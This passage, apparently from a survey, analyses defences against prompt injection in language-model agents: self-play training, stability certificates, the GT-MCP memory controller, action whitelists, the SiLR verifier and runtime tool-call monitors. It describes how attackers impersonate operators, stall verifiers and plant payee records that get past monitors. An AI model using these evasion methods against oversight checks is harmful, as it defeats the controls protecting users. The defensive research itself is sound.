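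In all three, the attacker moves first and the defender sees the complete prompt before answering. In prompt injection, the agent's tool calls come first and determine where the attacker can write.

In the zero-sum version, suppose a refusal scores 0 and an unsafe answer scores less than 0. The defender can always refuse, so its payoff at equilibrium is at least 0. If it answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt and push the payoff below 0, so at equilibrium the defender gives no unsafe answers. *MAGIC* does not need the game to be zero-sum, because its defender has to give a best response to every prompt.

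Both arguments depend on how refusal is scored. In *CoER*, an agent that stops without finishing the task gets −0.2. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether an instruction is legitimate. If it carries on, it completes the task safely with probability $1-p$, for a reward of 1, and does the attacker's task with probability $p$, for a reward of −1. Its expected reward is $1-2p$, which is above −0.2 whenever $p$ is below 0.6. Even a perfectly trained agent could therefore accept a 59% risk of a successful attack rather than stop.

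Paulus and colleagues reject zero-sum rewards because the attacker can win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They also keep the two models separate, since a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe to deploy. *MAGIC* adds that the opposing goals pull the weights of a shared model in different directions. Self-play with one model needs less computation, and normalising the training signal separately for each role reduces this conflict.

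Ready-made jailbreaks from the benchmark HarmBench succeeded 31.6% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 16.8% after self-play with a shared model and 4.7% after AdvGame. AdvGame may keep most of its advantage without a learning attacker. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from learning to break the defender, the HarmBench rate rose only to 5.1%, although the rate on another benchmark, WildJailbreak, rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. The full method generates its training texts with a moving average of each model's recent weights. Without this averaging, the rates rose to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak. The average changes more slowly than the latest weights, so it may steady the training much as a population of past opponents does.

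AdvGame also shows how a defender can be strong against attackers like the one it trained with and weaker against others. Its own attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 11.3% of requests. PAIR, an automated method that writes readable prompts, succeeded on 7.2%, but greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 25.3%, slightly more than against the self-play model. The attacker used in training was penalized for straying from natural language, so the defender was not trained on the unnatural strings that greedy coordinate gradient produces. On Llama-3.1-8B, the training also reduced compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 98.8% to 69.9%.

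A defender trained against jailbreaks may not be useful against injections. In the tests in *CoER*, the defender from *MAGIC* carried out 18.6% of the adaptive injected tasks but completed only 25.5% of the users' tasks when there was no attack. That defender uses an older 7-billion-parameter model, which may explain some of the low completion rate.

### When the attacker's search is stable

Training can also fail because the attacker's search is unstable. An attacker that follows the gradient can overshoot where the loss curves sharply, and then jump back and forth without finding a strong attack. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, study this problem for the minimax objective

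$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(\pi_\theta(s+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the agent's policy, $s$ is the state it observes, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is a shift of the state that the attacker chooses, with size at most $\varepsilon$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the agent's action with respect to the state, so $\|Jv\|$ measures how sensitive the action is to a small shift in direction $v$.

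A common way to stabilise the search is to require $\|Jv\| \le \gamma$ for every direction $v$ of length 1 and every state. But this makes the agent less responsive to changes it should react to. Mumcu and Yilmaz propose limiting the reaction only in the directions that the attacker's gradient search follows. Suppose the agent reacts with strength 1 along a first axis and 10 along a second, and the attacker's search moves only along the first. With $\gamma = 1$, the global rule forbids this agent but the directional rule allows it. Mumcu and Yilmaz prove that the directional rule allows at least as many policies as the global one, and strictly more when the search leaves some directions unused. The best policy under the directional rule therefore performs at least as well under normal conditions as the best policy under the global rule.

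Their second result concerns the size of the attacker's steps. If the limit $\gamma$ also holds between successive points of the search, in the direction of each step, then the curvature along the path is at most

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_L\,\gamma^2 + C$$

where $L_L$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the action changes, and $C$ limits the part of the curvature that comes from the policy itself. With a step size of at most $1/L_{\text{eff}}$, no step lowers the attacker's objective, so the search can't overshoot. For $L_L = 2$, $\gamma = 3$ and $C = 2$, the limit on the curvature is 20 and the largest safe step size is 0.05.

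The proof assumes a smooth loss, a differentiable policy, a finite number of search steps and a convex, bounded set of possible shifts. It also assumes that $C$ exists and stays fixed, although a large network might itself have very high curvature. Mumcu and Yilmaz report no experiments and state that $\delta$ represents a shock to the agent's environment, not an adversarial prompt. Injected text cannot change by arbitrarily small steps.

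A stable search can still miss the strongest attack, since it may stop at a local maximum. The directional rule also lets the agent react strongly in directions that the training attacker did not explore, and a different attacker might use them. The agent in the example reacts ten times as strongly along the second axis as along the first.

Nor does a stable search for the attacker make the whole training converge. Take the loss $xy$, where the agent chooses $x$ to lower it and the attacker chooses $y$ to raise it. For a fixed $x$, the loss is a straight line in $y$, so the attacker's search has no curvature to cause trouble. If both sides update at the same time with step size $\eta$, the new values are $x - \eta y$ and $y + \eta x$, and

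$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, but the pair spirals outward, moving further from it with each update. With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by about 64% in 100 updates, and smaller steps slow this growth but do not stop it.

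## Injected text as a disturbance in a feedback loop

Co-training is meant to make an agent resist the injections it reads. A control engineer would instead assume that some injections affect the agent, and ask how far they can push it off course and whether it recovers.

### The agent as a controller

A controller repeatedly measures a system and acts to keep it near a target. In a feedback-loop model of an agent, the agent is the controller, its context and environment are the state, and its tool outputs are the measurements. Injected text is an adversarial disturbance, an input that an opponent chooses within stated limits. It first acts as a misleading measurement, then stays in the context as part of the state and influences later actions.

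In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) model an agent whose memory changes at a rate that depends on its current contents, the latest measurements, the tool outputs and the messages from people or other agents. They split each message into its intended content and an error term for ambiguous language, but they set the error term to zero and leave it for later work. Their stability conditions cover slow tools and frequent changes of strategy but not misleading text.

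### Input-to-state stability

Let $x(t)$ be the agent's deviation at step $t$, meaning the difference between its actual state and the state it would have reached without injections. Let $d(t)$ be the disturbance at that step. The system has input-to-state stability if

$$|x(t)| \;\le\; \beta\big(|x(0)|,\, t\big) + \gamma\Big(\max_{s<t} |d(s)|\Big)$$

The function $\beta$ limits the effect of the starting point and shrinks to zero over time. The function $\gamma$ limits the effect of the disturbance, and it grows from zero as the disturbance gets larger. An opponent can still cause a deviation, but a small disturbance can cause only a small deviation.

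In the simplest example, the deviation is a single number that follows

$$x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t) + d(t), \qquad |d(t)| \le 1$$

The system removes a fifth of its deviation at every step. If the deviation starts at zero and an opponent always pushes with full strength, it reaches 1, then 1.8, then 2.44. After $n$ steps the deviation is $5(1 - 0.8^n)$, so it always stays below 5. If the opponent stops pushing, the deviation shrinks by about 89% within ten steps.

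With 1.0 in place of 0.8, the system corrects nothing. The deviation can grow by 1 at every step without limit, and a single push has a permanent effect. Resetting the system to a trusted state every ten steps caps the deviation at 10.

An ordinary agent is closer to the second system, because text stays in its context until something removes it. If the agent also draws further conclusions from a false claim, the factor may be above 1. With a factor of 1.1, the deviation can reach about 16 after ten steps and 1,164 after fifty.

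The reset works only if the trusted state is clean. If each reset leaves half of the deviation in place, because the saved copy already contains some of the injected text, the cap rises from 10 to 20. If it leaves 90%, the cap is 100.

### Charging the disturbance for its energy

The example fixes the controller and limits each push. Minimax control instead chooses the best controller and lets the opponent push as hard as it likes, at a price. Take a system that does not correct itself, and let the controller add a correction $u(t)$:

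$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t)$$

The controller minimises, and the disturbance maximises, the cost

$$\min_{u}\,\max_{d}\; \sum_{t} \Big[x(t)^2 + u(t)^2 - \lambda\, d(t)^2\Big]$$

The first two terms penalize the controller for deviations and for the effort of correcting them. The last term penalizes the disturbance for its energy (the sum of its squares), weighted by $\lambda$. The best controller corrects a fixed share of the deviation at every step. The last column of the table gives the largest deviation under this controller when the disturbance at each step is at most 1.

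| Price $\lambda$ | Share corrected per step | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 62% | 1.62 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.32 |
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |

When the penalty on disturbances is lower, the best controller corrects more strongly. If the penalty falls below 2, no controller can keep the worst-case loss finite. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) studies this kind of problem for linear systems, including a version in which the opponent has a fixed energy budget instead of a penalty.

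For an agent, a stronger correction could mean deleting more of the recent context, including text that the user needs. A controller that fully corrects every deviation would delete everything it can't verify.

The energy penalty also favours slow attacks. If nothing corrects the system, ten pushes of 0.1 move it as far as one push of 1 but use a tenth of the energy. This may be realistic for an attacker who steers a long conversation gradually, but nothing suggests that the effort needed to write text grows with the square of its effect.

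### GT-MCP

*Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* applies this view to a language model's memory. Its system, GT-MCP, dates from June 2026 and keeps a validated context $c_t$ apart from the untrusted text $\Delta c_t$ that arrives with each turn, such as web pages and tool outputs. The models see both together, as the observed context $\tilde{c}_t$, but only the answer $\hat{y}_t$ that a controller selects can change the memory:

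$$\tilde{c}_t = c_t \oplus \Delta c_t, \qquad c_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(c_t,\, \hat{y}_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the update rule. An injection can therefore put false information into the memory only if it influences a model's answer and the controller then selects that answer.

Three models, GPT-5.3, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1, answer each query from the same observed context. The controller breaks each answer $i$ into separate claims and computes a trust score

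$$T_i = w_1 G_i + w_2 A_i - w_3 D_i$$

$G_i$ measures how well earlier validated claims support the new ones, $A_i$ measures how closely the answer agrees with the other two, and $D_i$ measures how much the memory would drift if the controller accepted the answer. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive. Claims that look like instructions get a low support score by default. The controller picks the answer with the highest total.

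If the selected answer's drift is above a threshold, the controller quarantines poorly supported fragments and may go back to an earlier checkpoint. It picks the checkpoint with the lowest sum of estimated risk and a penalty for each checkpoint it goes back. With risks of 0.9 now, 0.3 one checkpoint back and 0.25 two back, and a penalty of 0.1 per checkpoint, the sums are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.45, so it goes back one. In the scalar example, selection corresponds to making $d$ smaller and recovery corresponds to the reset.

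The researchers describe the contest as a repeated Stackelberg game with the controller as leader. The attacker gains 1 point for each success and loses points for text that looks out of place, a penalty that resembles the energy charge. The defender loses points for unsafe answers and for any distance between its memory and an ideal one. The paper also states a minimax objective, but the two payoffs are not opposites, because the attacker's penalty does not benefit the defender. The researchers do not solve the game. They propose tuning the weights and thresholds on simulated attacks and leave convergence guarantees to future work.

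### The 500-turn test

Each test run had 500 turns, 172 of them with attacks. The table compares GT-MCP with simpler defences and with versions of it that lack one component.

| Method | Turns with a successful injection | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 17.8% | 8.91 |
| Majority vote of three models | 9.6% | 5.37 |
| Prompt filter | 7.4% | 4.82 |
| Cleaning of retrieved text | 5.8% | 3.77 |
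| GT-MCP without the drift score | 4.5% | 2.07 |
| GT-MCP without the support score | 3.8% | 1.18 |
| GT-MCP without the agreement score | 2.9% | 0.97 |
| GT-MCP without recovery | 1.6% | 0.61 |
| GT-MCP | 0.0% | 0.11 |

The percentages are shares of all turns, including the 328 without an attack. If every success happened on an attacked turn, the single model failed on about 52% of those turns and the majority vote on about 28%. Every component of GT-MCP seems to contribute, and the whole system takes about twice as long per token as a single model.

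The researchers call the attacker adaptive, but every method faced the same schedule of attacks, so the attacks were not optimised against GT-MCP. Its attack success rate of zero is therefore comparable to the near-zero rates that other defences reported before Nasr and colleagues attacked them. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 172 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.7%.

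GT-MCP also assumes at most one of the three models is compromised at a time. But all three read the same untrusted text, so one injection can mislead two or three at once and raise their agreement score. The failures of the majority vote suggest this happens often.

The drift figures also don't fit the paper's definition of drift as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that cannot exceed about 0.69. The two turns that triggered recovery both had a drift of 27.63, which is the natural logarithm of $10^{12}$. A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives this value when all of the weight moves to topics that previously had none and the software replaces the zeros with $10^{-12}$. If that is what happened, the figure depends on the constant the programmer chose, and would have been 13.8 with $10^{-6}$.

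The drift was exactly zero on at least 95% of turns, so the measure worked more as a yes-or-no signal than as a graded one. A memory that never changed would have zero drift, so it is unclear how much the memory learned from the 328 harmless turns. The paper's utility score combines safety and stability and does not measure whether users got correct answers.

### Machine-checked stability certificates

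GT-MCP's evidence comes from tests. A stability certificate is a mathematical proof that the deviation stays bounded, and it usually rests on a Lyapunov function. This function, $V$, assigns a number to each state that measures how far the system is from its target. If the proof establishes that, for every permitted disturbance,

$$V(\text{next state}) \;\le\; \rho\, V(\text{current state}) + \delta, \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

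then $V$ eventually falls to about $\delta/(1-\rho)$ or below. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\delta = 1$, this limit is 5, as in the scalar example.

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) contains a certificate of this form for a vehicle that pursues a manoeuvring target. The proof covers every response to the pursuer that the target's engine allows, whereas a simulation can only sample them. It is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, explain that Lean's kernel, a small program, re-checks each certificate against the formal definitions. The engine's maximum thrust sets a physical limit on the disturbance.

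*Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) claims a stability certificate for language model agents that defend company networks. The agents choose settings for the software that monitors and protects individual computers. Conventional programs work out the best response to an intruder, update estimates of the intruder's position and analyse attack graphs, which map the routes through a network. The language model then must choose from a finite catalogue of actions. The paper reports a Lean proof without gaps that the system has input-to-state stability against an intelligent adversary. It also reports that the claims hold with a margin on 282 attack graphs from real companies.

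The disturbance in this model is the intruder's activity in the network, not injected text, and it also comes from a finite catalogue. The result is still relevant to prompt injection because *Stable Agentic Control* extends the certificate to any controller that selects from the catalogue of control actions. An injection that dictates the language model's choice only replaces one such controller with another, so the bound should still hold.

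A guarantee that covers every choice of action must hold for the worst one. Suppose the catalogue has two actions, one that halves the deviation at each step and one that multiplies it by 0.8. With pushes of at most 1, a good agent keeps the deviation below 2, and an agent under the attacker's control still keeps it below 5, so the harm from the injection is limited. If the catalogue also contained an action that multiplies the deviation by 1.05, an attacker who could make the agent repeat it could make the deviation grow without limit.

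Checking each action separately isn't enough when the state has several parts. Suppose one action turns the state $(x, y)$ into $(2y, 0)$ and another turns it into $(0, 2x)$. Repeating either action alone brings the system to zero in two steps. But an agent that alternates between them goes from $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 4)$, so the deviation quadruples every two steps. Eslami and Yu note that one can certify such switching if changes are rare enough on average, but an injection might make the agent switch more often. A certificate with a single $V$ that shrinks under every action covers every sequence of choices, so it rules out this growth.

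The Lean proof concerns a model of the network. It can't establish that the attack graph includes every route or that nobody has tampered with the tools.

### A disturbance budget for text generation

In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) put the feedback loop inside the language model. They treat the model's layers as time steps, so each token's internal representation changes from one layer to the next. A classifier scores the last token's representation for toxicity. The clearance $h$ is the distance between this score and the highest score allowed. A controller adjusts the first token's representation, which affects the last token through the model's attention.

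Earlier filters of this kind keep $h$ from falling below zero. Singh and colleagues want to keep it above a margin $\varepsilon$, and use a barrier Lyapunov function such as

$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h - \varepsilon}$$

which grows without limit as $h$ falls towards $\varepsilon$. As long as $V$ stays finite, the clearance cannot reach the margin. When $h$ is below a target level $h_c$, the controller has to make it rise at a rate of at least

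$$w(h) = k\,\frac{V(h) - V(h_c)}{|V'(h)|}$$

where $k$ sets the speed of recovery. The disturbance is an error of size at most $\delta$ in the controller's adjustment, and $L$ is the largest sensitivity of the system to such errors. With the simplest design choices, the guarantee holds if $L\delta$ is no larger than the maximum of $w$ between $\varepsilon$ and $h_c$.

The paper's simulation uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $h_c = 0.3$ and $k = 2$, so the maximum of $w$ is about 0.117. Without a disturbance, the clearance never falls below 0.3 in a run that starts at or above 0.3 and satisfies the paper's other conditions. The guaranteed clearance drops to 0.27 when $L\delta = 0.05$ and to 0.23 when $L\delta = 0.10$. There is no guarantee when $L\delta$ is above 0.117.

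The simulation used a model with only two tokens. With disturbances of up to 0.10, the clearance fell below the margin in 42% of runs, and the text became toxic in 18%, compared with 55% for an earlier filter. With disturbances of up to 0.20, the text became toxic in 65% of runs, compared with 78% for the earlier filter. Even without a disturbance, the clearance fell below the margin in 1.3% of runs, probably because the simulation moved in discrete steps while the proof assumes continuous adjustment. The filter also used about 56 times as much control effort. Singh and colleagues say that the simulation does not confirm the disturbance budget, and they make no claims about deployed models.

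Singh and colleagues' disturbance also differs from an injection because it acts at the same place as the controller, while an injection changes the starting state by adding tokens to the prompt. Software can check before generation whether a prompt meets the guarantee's starting conditions, but they do not cover prompts that fail the check.

### The size of a text

Each of these bounds needs a measure of the disturbance's size. Thrust has a unit and a maximum, but text has no agreed measure of size. Pages of irrelevant text may have no effect on an agent, while one changed digit in an account number can send a payment to the wrong person.

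Suppose we measure injections by their number of tokens, and the worst possible harm is $M$. If one sentence of 20 tokens can cause this harm, then $\gamma(20)$ must be at least $M$. The bound is then at least $M$ for any text of 20 tokens or more, so it rules out no possible level of harm. We could get a better bound by assuming that attackers write fewer than 20 tokens, but that would leave out the attack that worries us. The same dilemma arises for any measure that assigns small sizes to some very harmful texts.

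GT-MCP limits the attacker by how unusual the injected text looks, using signals such as a change of topic or contradictions. A small disturbance in an ordinary control problem has a small effect, but text that counts as a small disturbance here can be more dangerous because it is inconspicuous. For example, Gong and colleagues' most successful injections asked for something close to the correct answer. In GT-MCP's own test, one of the two turns that triggered recovery involved false evidence that stayed close to the user's task.

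A probability can't replace the missing limit either. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model sets goals or parameters for a fast conventional controller. Du and Chan model the language model's mistakes as a disturbance that is unlikely to exceed a given size. If the fast controller has input-to-state stability and reacts smoothly to its parameters, the whole system should stay near its target. They call this a design template, not a theorem. The template suits random mistakes better than attacks. If a dangerous mistake happens on 1% of ordinary inputs, an attacker who learns which inputs cause it can make it happen every time.

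### Measuring in representation space

One way to measure the disturbance is by the change in the model's internal representations. *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) similarly applied stability theory to neural networks and measured the change in the input with a standard mathematical distance. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) likewise assumes that the perturbation has a limited norm and changes smoothly. These assumptions fit images and physical systems, where an opponent can make arbitrarily small changes.

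The smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes one token. The guarantee covers no attacks if the allowed distance is too short for any such change. A distance long enough to allow some replacements may also allow one that puts a wrong digit in the account number.

The guaranteed bound can also be far too loose. If each of 30 layers can at most double a difference, the bound on the output difference is about a billion times the original. The real effect is usually much smaller, but a defender can't rely on that when an attacker is searching for exceptions.

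A distance designed around injections could do better. For example, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when they measured more role confusion. But this correlation does not establish a bound, and a few attacks worked even when role confusion was lowest.

The defender can also try to make the agent less sensitive to injected text, which lowers $\gamma$ instead of limiting $d$. *RAISED* (2026) trains a model to behave on a contaminated context as the original model does on the clean one, so that it still uses tool outputs but does not react to the injected passage. This goal does not require a measure of text. However, *RAISED* considers only static attacks, and the average response to a fixed set of injections can be small even if the worst response is large.

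### Limiting the number of injections

Counting the sources an attacker controls avoids the need for a distance, since a developer can at least state that number. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a test. Five agents judged whether claims were true after retrieving ten passages, some of which the researchers had replaced with false ones. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts, excluding cases in which the agent declined to judge.

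| False passages out of ten | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

The first false passage added 32 percentage points, and the next four together added 18. Limiting an attacker to one passage instead of five therefore removes only about a third of the damage. Passages in the style of a news agency misled the agents 54.8% of the time, compared with 36.9% for passages written like rumours. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and current ones may be harder to mislead. The passages contained false claims rather than instructions, but an instruction that succeeds does not need to be repeated either.

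In a second experiment, the researchers added fake papers that cite one another in a circle. GPT-4o entered these loops in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. An agent can waste its steps in a loop without accepting any false claim, so a measure of how misleading each text is would miss the attack.

In the scalar example, limiting the number of pushes keeps their effects from accumulating but does not limit the effect of a single push. If an opponent can push once every ten steps with strength $D$, and the system removes a fifth of the deviation per step, the deviation never exceeds $1.12D$, a bound that is useful only if we know $D$.

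Isolation can provide that limit for some tasks. A defender can ask the model the same question ten times, each time with a different passage, and take a majority vote. Each false passage can then change only one vote, whatever it contains. If the vote would be eight to two with clean passages, replacing two of them with false ones can at most make it six to four, and the answer stays the same. GT-MCP's three models do not provide this protection because they all read the same text. Voting also works only if the question can be answered from a single passage. An agent that has to read an invoice and then pay it can't take a vote among ten unrelated documents.

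### Measuring the effect on actions

The remaining reply is to ignore the text and measure what the agent does. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a new way to manage an agent's memory, counts an injection as successful when the agent's actions or observations diverge from those of a clean run. This definition covers the wrong digit in the account number, because the payment goes to a different account. A tester can measure the divergence by comparing runs with and without the injected text.

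But assuming that the attacker's injections change the agent's actions by at most 1 would be circular, because it assumes that the agent is robust. Something other than the language model, such as a filter that accepts only certain actions, has to enforce the limit.

*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes security measures for networked devices and a conventional program selects from them. The program accepts only measures that are on an approved list, fit the available resources and do not conflict with each other. The paper models an attack as a bounded change to the language model's input and draws two conclusions. The first is that the selected measures always come from the approved list, which would be true even without the bound. The second is that the selection stays exactly the same,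 but only if the attack does not change which combination scores highest, and that condition assumes most of the conclusion.

A limit on actions also provides a unit for measuring the disturbance, which text lacks. If a payment system lets an agent transfer at most $100 a day, $d$ is at most $100, whatever the agent has read. Losses carry over in full from one day to the next, so the factor is 1.0. An audit every ten days that finds and reverses all wrong payments caps the loss at $1,000.

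The cap depends on the audit's ability to reverse the damage. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, but a leaked password can't be taken back once a stranger has read it. For leaks, the factor is 1.0 and no reset exists, so the only useful limit is one that prevents the first leak.

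## Limiting what injected text can change

A daily payment limit holds no matter what an agent has read, because the payment system enforces it without using the injected text. The same idea gives a general bound on the harm an injection can do.

### A bound that ignores the wording

Suppose an agent can act only through a check, a conventional program that lets an action through if it belongs to a permitted set $A$ and blocks everything else. Let $X$ be the set of all texts an attacker could write, $a(x)$ the action that takes effect after the agent reads the text $x$, and $c$ the cost of an action to the user. If the attacker can alter neither the check nor the information it uses, then

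$$\max_{x \in X}\, c\big(a(x)\big) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A}\, c(a)$$

Every text leads to either a permitted action or a blocked one, and we can include "do nothing" in $A$. We can make this argument without measuring a text's size or assuming anything about how the model reacts to it.

An office assistant might have five permitted actions, each scored by the harm it does if done wrongly: searching the calendar (0), saving a draft (0), marking an email as read (1), archiving an email (2) and declining a meeting (3). No injection can make a single action do more than 3 units of harm. An attacker who fully controls the model can reach that maximum by making it decline an important meeting.

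Over ten actions, the attacker can do up to 30 units of damage if the damage from each action adds up, but it may not. Marking an email as read does 1 unit of damage and archiving it does 2, but if the two together keep the user from seeing the email, the user may miss a deadline, which does 20. The defender therefore has to assess combinations of actions as well as single ones.

The permitted set also has to specify the details of each action. If it simply allows "send an email", it allows any message to any recipient, including one that sends the user's passwords to a stranger.

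### Selecting from an approved list

In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, a language model proposes security measures for networked devices. The approved list has ten measures, such as blacklisting senders and dividing the network into segments. A conventional program scores the combinations that fit the available resources and contain no conflicts, then selects the best one to activate.

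The output stays on that list for every possible injection, but an attack can still change it by changing which combination scores highest. This could easily happen. In one of the paper's examples, a blacklist with segmentation scores 4.27 as a response to a flood of traffic, and a blacklist with logging scores 3.11. If an injection made the model leave segmentation out of its proposals, the program would select the blacklist with logging. Both combinations are approved, but the second records events instead of adding a barrier.

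The guarantee that the selected measures fit the available resources is also weaker than the one about the list. In the paper, the attacker can distort the signals that report free memory and processor time, and the program uses those signals to decide what fits. An attacker who made a busy device look idle could get the program to approve more measures than the device can run. The list and the table of conflicting measures don't have this weakness because the developers fix them in advance.

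The experiments replayed recorded network attacks and included no injections. A final check rejected 99.2% of 500 plans in one test and 99.5% of 1,000 in another. After each rejection, the system used a simple fallback such as limiting traffic. The researchers interpret these rates as strict enforcement, but the reasons they list account for only 22 of the 496 rejections in the first test. An injection can influence little in a system that nearly always uses its fallback, but such a system also benefits little from having a language model.

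### Testing each action on a copy

A fixed list works poorly when an action's effect depends on the situation. The same change to a generator may relieve a power line one day and overload it another. In *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model controls a simulated power network in which some lines are already overloaded. Before an action takes effect, a verifier copies the live simulator, runs the action on the copy and compares the result with the current state. If the action fails the comparison, the model can propose another, up to three per step.

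Let $S$ be the set of overloaded lines and $\sigma_i$ the size of the overload on line $i$, with primes for the values after the action. The verifier accepts the action if it is a valid command and

$$S' \subseteq S \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_i' \le \max\big(1.05\,\sigma_i,\; \sigma_i + 0.001\big) \;\text{ for every } i \in S$$

An action may not cause a new line overload or increase an existing one by more than a small tolerance. Comparing total overload would be less safe. If two lines have overloads of 10 each and an action changes them to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 although the first line is in much more danger. Zhou and colleagues prove that any single score that replaces the line-by-line comparison will accept some actions that add an overload or make one worse.

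The set of overloaded lines therefore never grows, whatever the model proposes. The bound on each line's overload is looser because the tolerance compounds with each step. An overload could be 48% larger than at the start after eight steps, and more than eleven times as large after fifty.

Both results assume that the real system responds exactly as the copy does. That is true in these experiments because the "real" system is also a simulator, but a physical network would differ from its simulated copy. An operator who knew the size of the error could leave a margin. For instance, if the copy can be wrong by two percentage points, the operator could treat a line as overloaded at 98% of capacity.

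### Attacks on the verifier's rule

Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker more power than most injections have. The attacker could rewrite the system prompt and add text to every observation in a run, but could not change the simulator or the verifier. In one family of attacks, the attacker impersonated an operator and demanded an extreme setting. In another, it falsely reported that all readings were normal, and in a third, it told the model to change almost nothing. None of the 60 runs left the network worse off than doing nothing would have, and none ended with a false report of recovery.

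Attacks in the fourth family tried to concentrate the overload on one line while keeping the total overload and the set of overloaded lines within normal bounds. In 120 such cases, a check on the total accepted 43 harmful steps, a check on the set alone accepted 11, and the full rule accepted none.

The researchers also listed every physically unsafe single action in the states they studied and ran each one through the checks. This is more informative than testing a sample of injections, because any injected text can only lead to one of the available actions. The table shows how many unsafe actions passed each check.

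| Check | Power network, 558 unsafe actions | Building energy, 11,311 unsafe actions | Power network with voltage limits, 42,410 unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total overload | 108 | 7,204 | 17,200 |
| Set of overloaded parts only | 258 | 432 | 26,817 |
| Full rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the building tests, the researchers judged safety by a separate criterion based on battery charge and the load on supply lines. This makes the zero for those tests more convincing, because a zero would mean little if "unsafe" just meant "rejected by the full rule". The lists cover only single steps in the states the researchers studied, not sequences of steps.

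The verifier also fails to stop attacks that change almost nothing. An action that leaves every overload as it was satisfies both conditions, and the verifier even labels it "safe progress". A model under the attacker's control can repeat such actions until the run ends, so the network never recovers even though every action is admissible. Zhou and colleagues do not count this as a successful attack, because they compare the final state with the result of doing nothing and report recovery separately. But leaving a line overloaded may be the harm the attacker wants to do to its owner.

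No check of this kind can prevent stalling, because it can block a bad action but cannot supply a good one. It would help to set a deadline after which a conventional controller takes over. That fallback was available in the main benchmark, where such a controller could solve all 24 scenarios, but an assistant that answers emails usually has no such fallback.

### Rules about the history of tool calls

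A check on an email or banking agent can compare each action with what happened earlier in the run, because the agent has no simulator to predict what a stranger will do with a leaked file. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote rules for such checks in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. For example, a rule can require that an agent export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. An existing program called a monitor then searches a log of tool calls for violations.

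A monitor checked recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC against five general rules, each requiring an approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion. STAC is a set of 483 attacks in which a chain of individually harmless tool calls ends in a harmful one. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the STAC chains, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, because the user sends one message and the agent then works alone. The rules therefore flagged every action they classed as risky, which a simple keyword list could also do.

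A more precise rule used more of the history and flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of 25 harmless banking runs, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

But the agent's history contains text that the attacker wrote. When the researchers added one line that made the attacker's account look like an existing payee, the rule no longer flagged 94% of the runs it had caught. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of cases. The permitted set now depends on the text, so we have to write it as $A(x)$, and the bound becomes

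$$\max_{x \in X}\, c\big(a(x)\big) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X}\, \max_{a \in A(x)} c(a)$$

The right-hand side now contains the search over all texts that the original argument had removed. If some text can put a transfer to the attacker on the permitted list, the bound is as high as the cost of that transfer.

Kekatos and colleagues repaired the rule by accepting a payee only from the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted lines then failed in every case, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. The two versions behave identically on data without such lines, so ordinary testing would not have shown which was safe. The repair covers only the tested attack. An attacker who can forge a lookup or compromise the bank's tool can still get past it. Genuine records can also contain entries that outsiders create, such as incoming payments, so it would be safer to trust only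 accounts the user has paid before.

These results all come from recordings. The monitor flagged something before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, and flagged that call itself in another 17.7%. A live system could have intervened at those points, but the recordings can't show what the agent would have done next.

### Training the model to act as if the injection were absent

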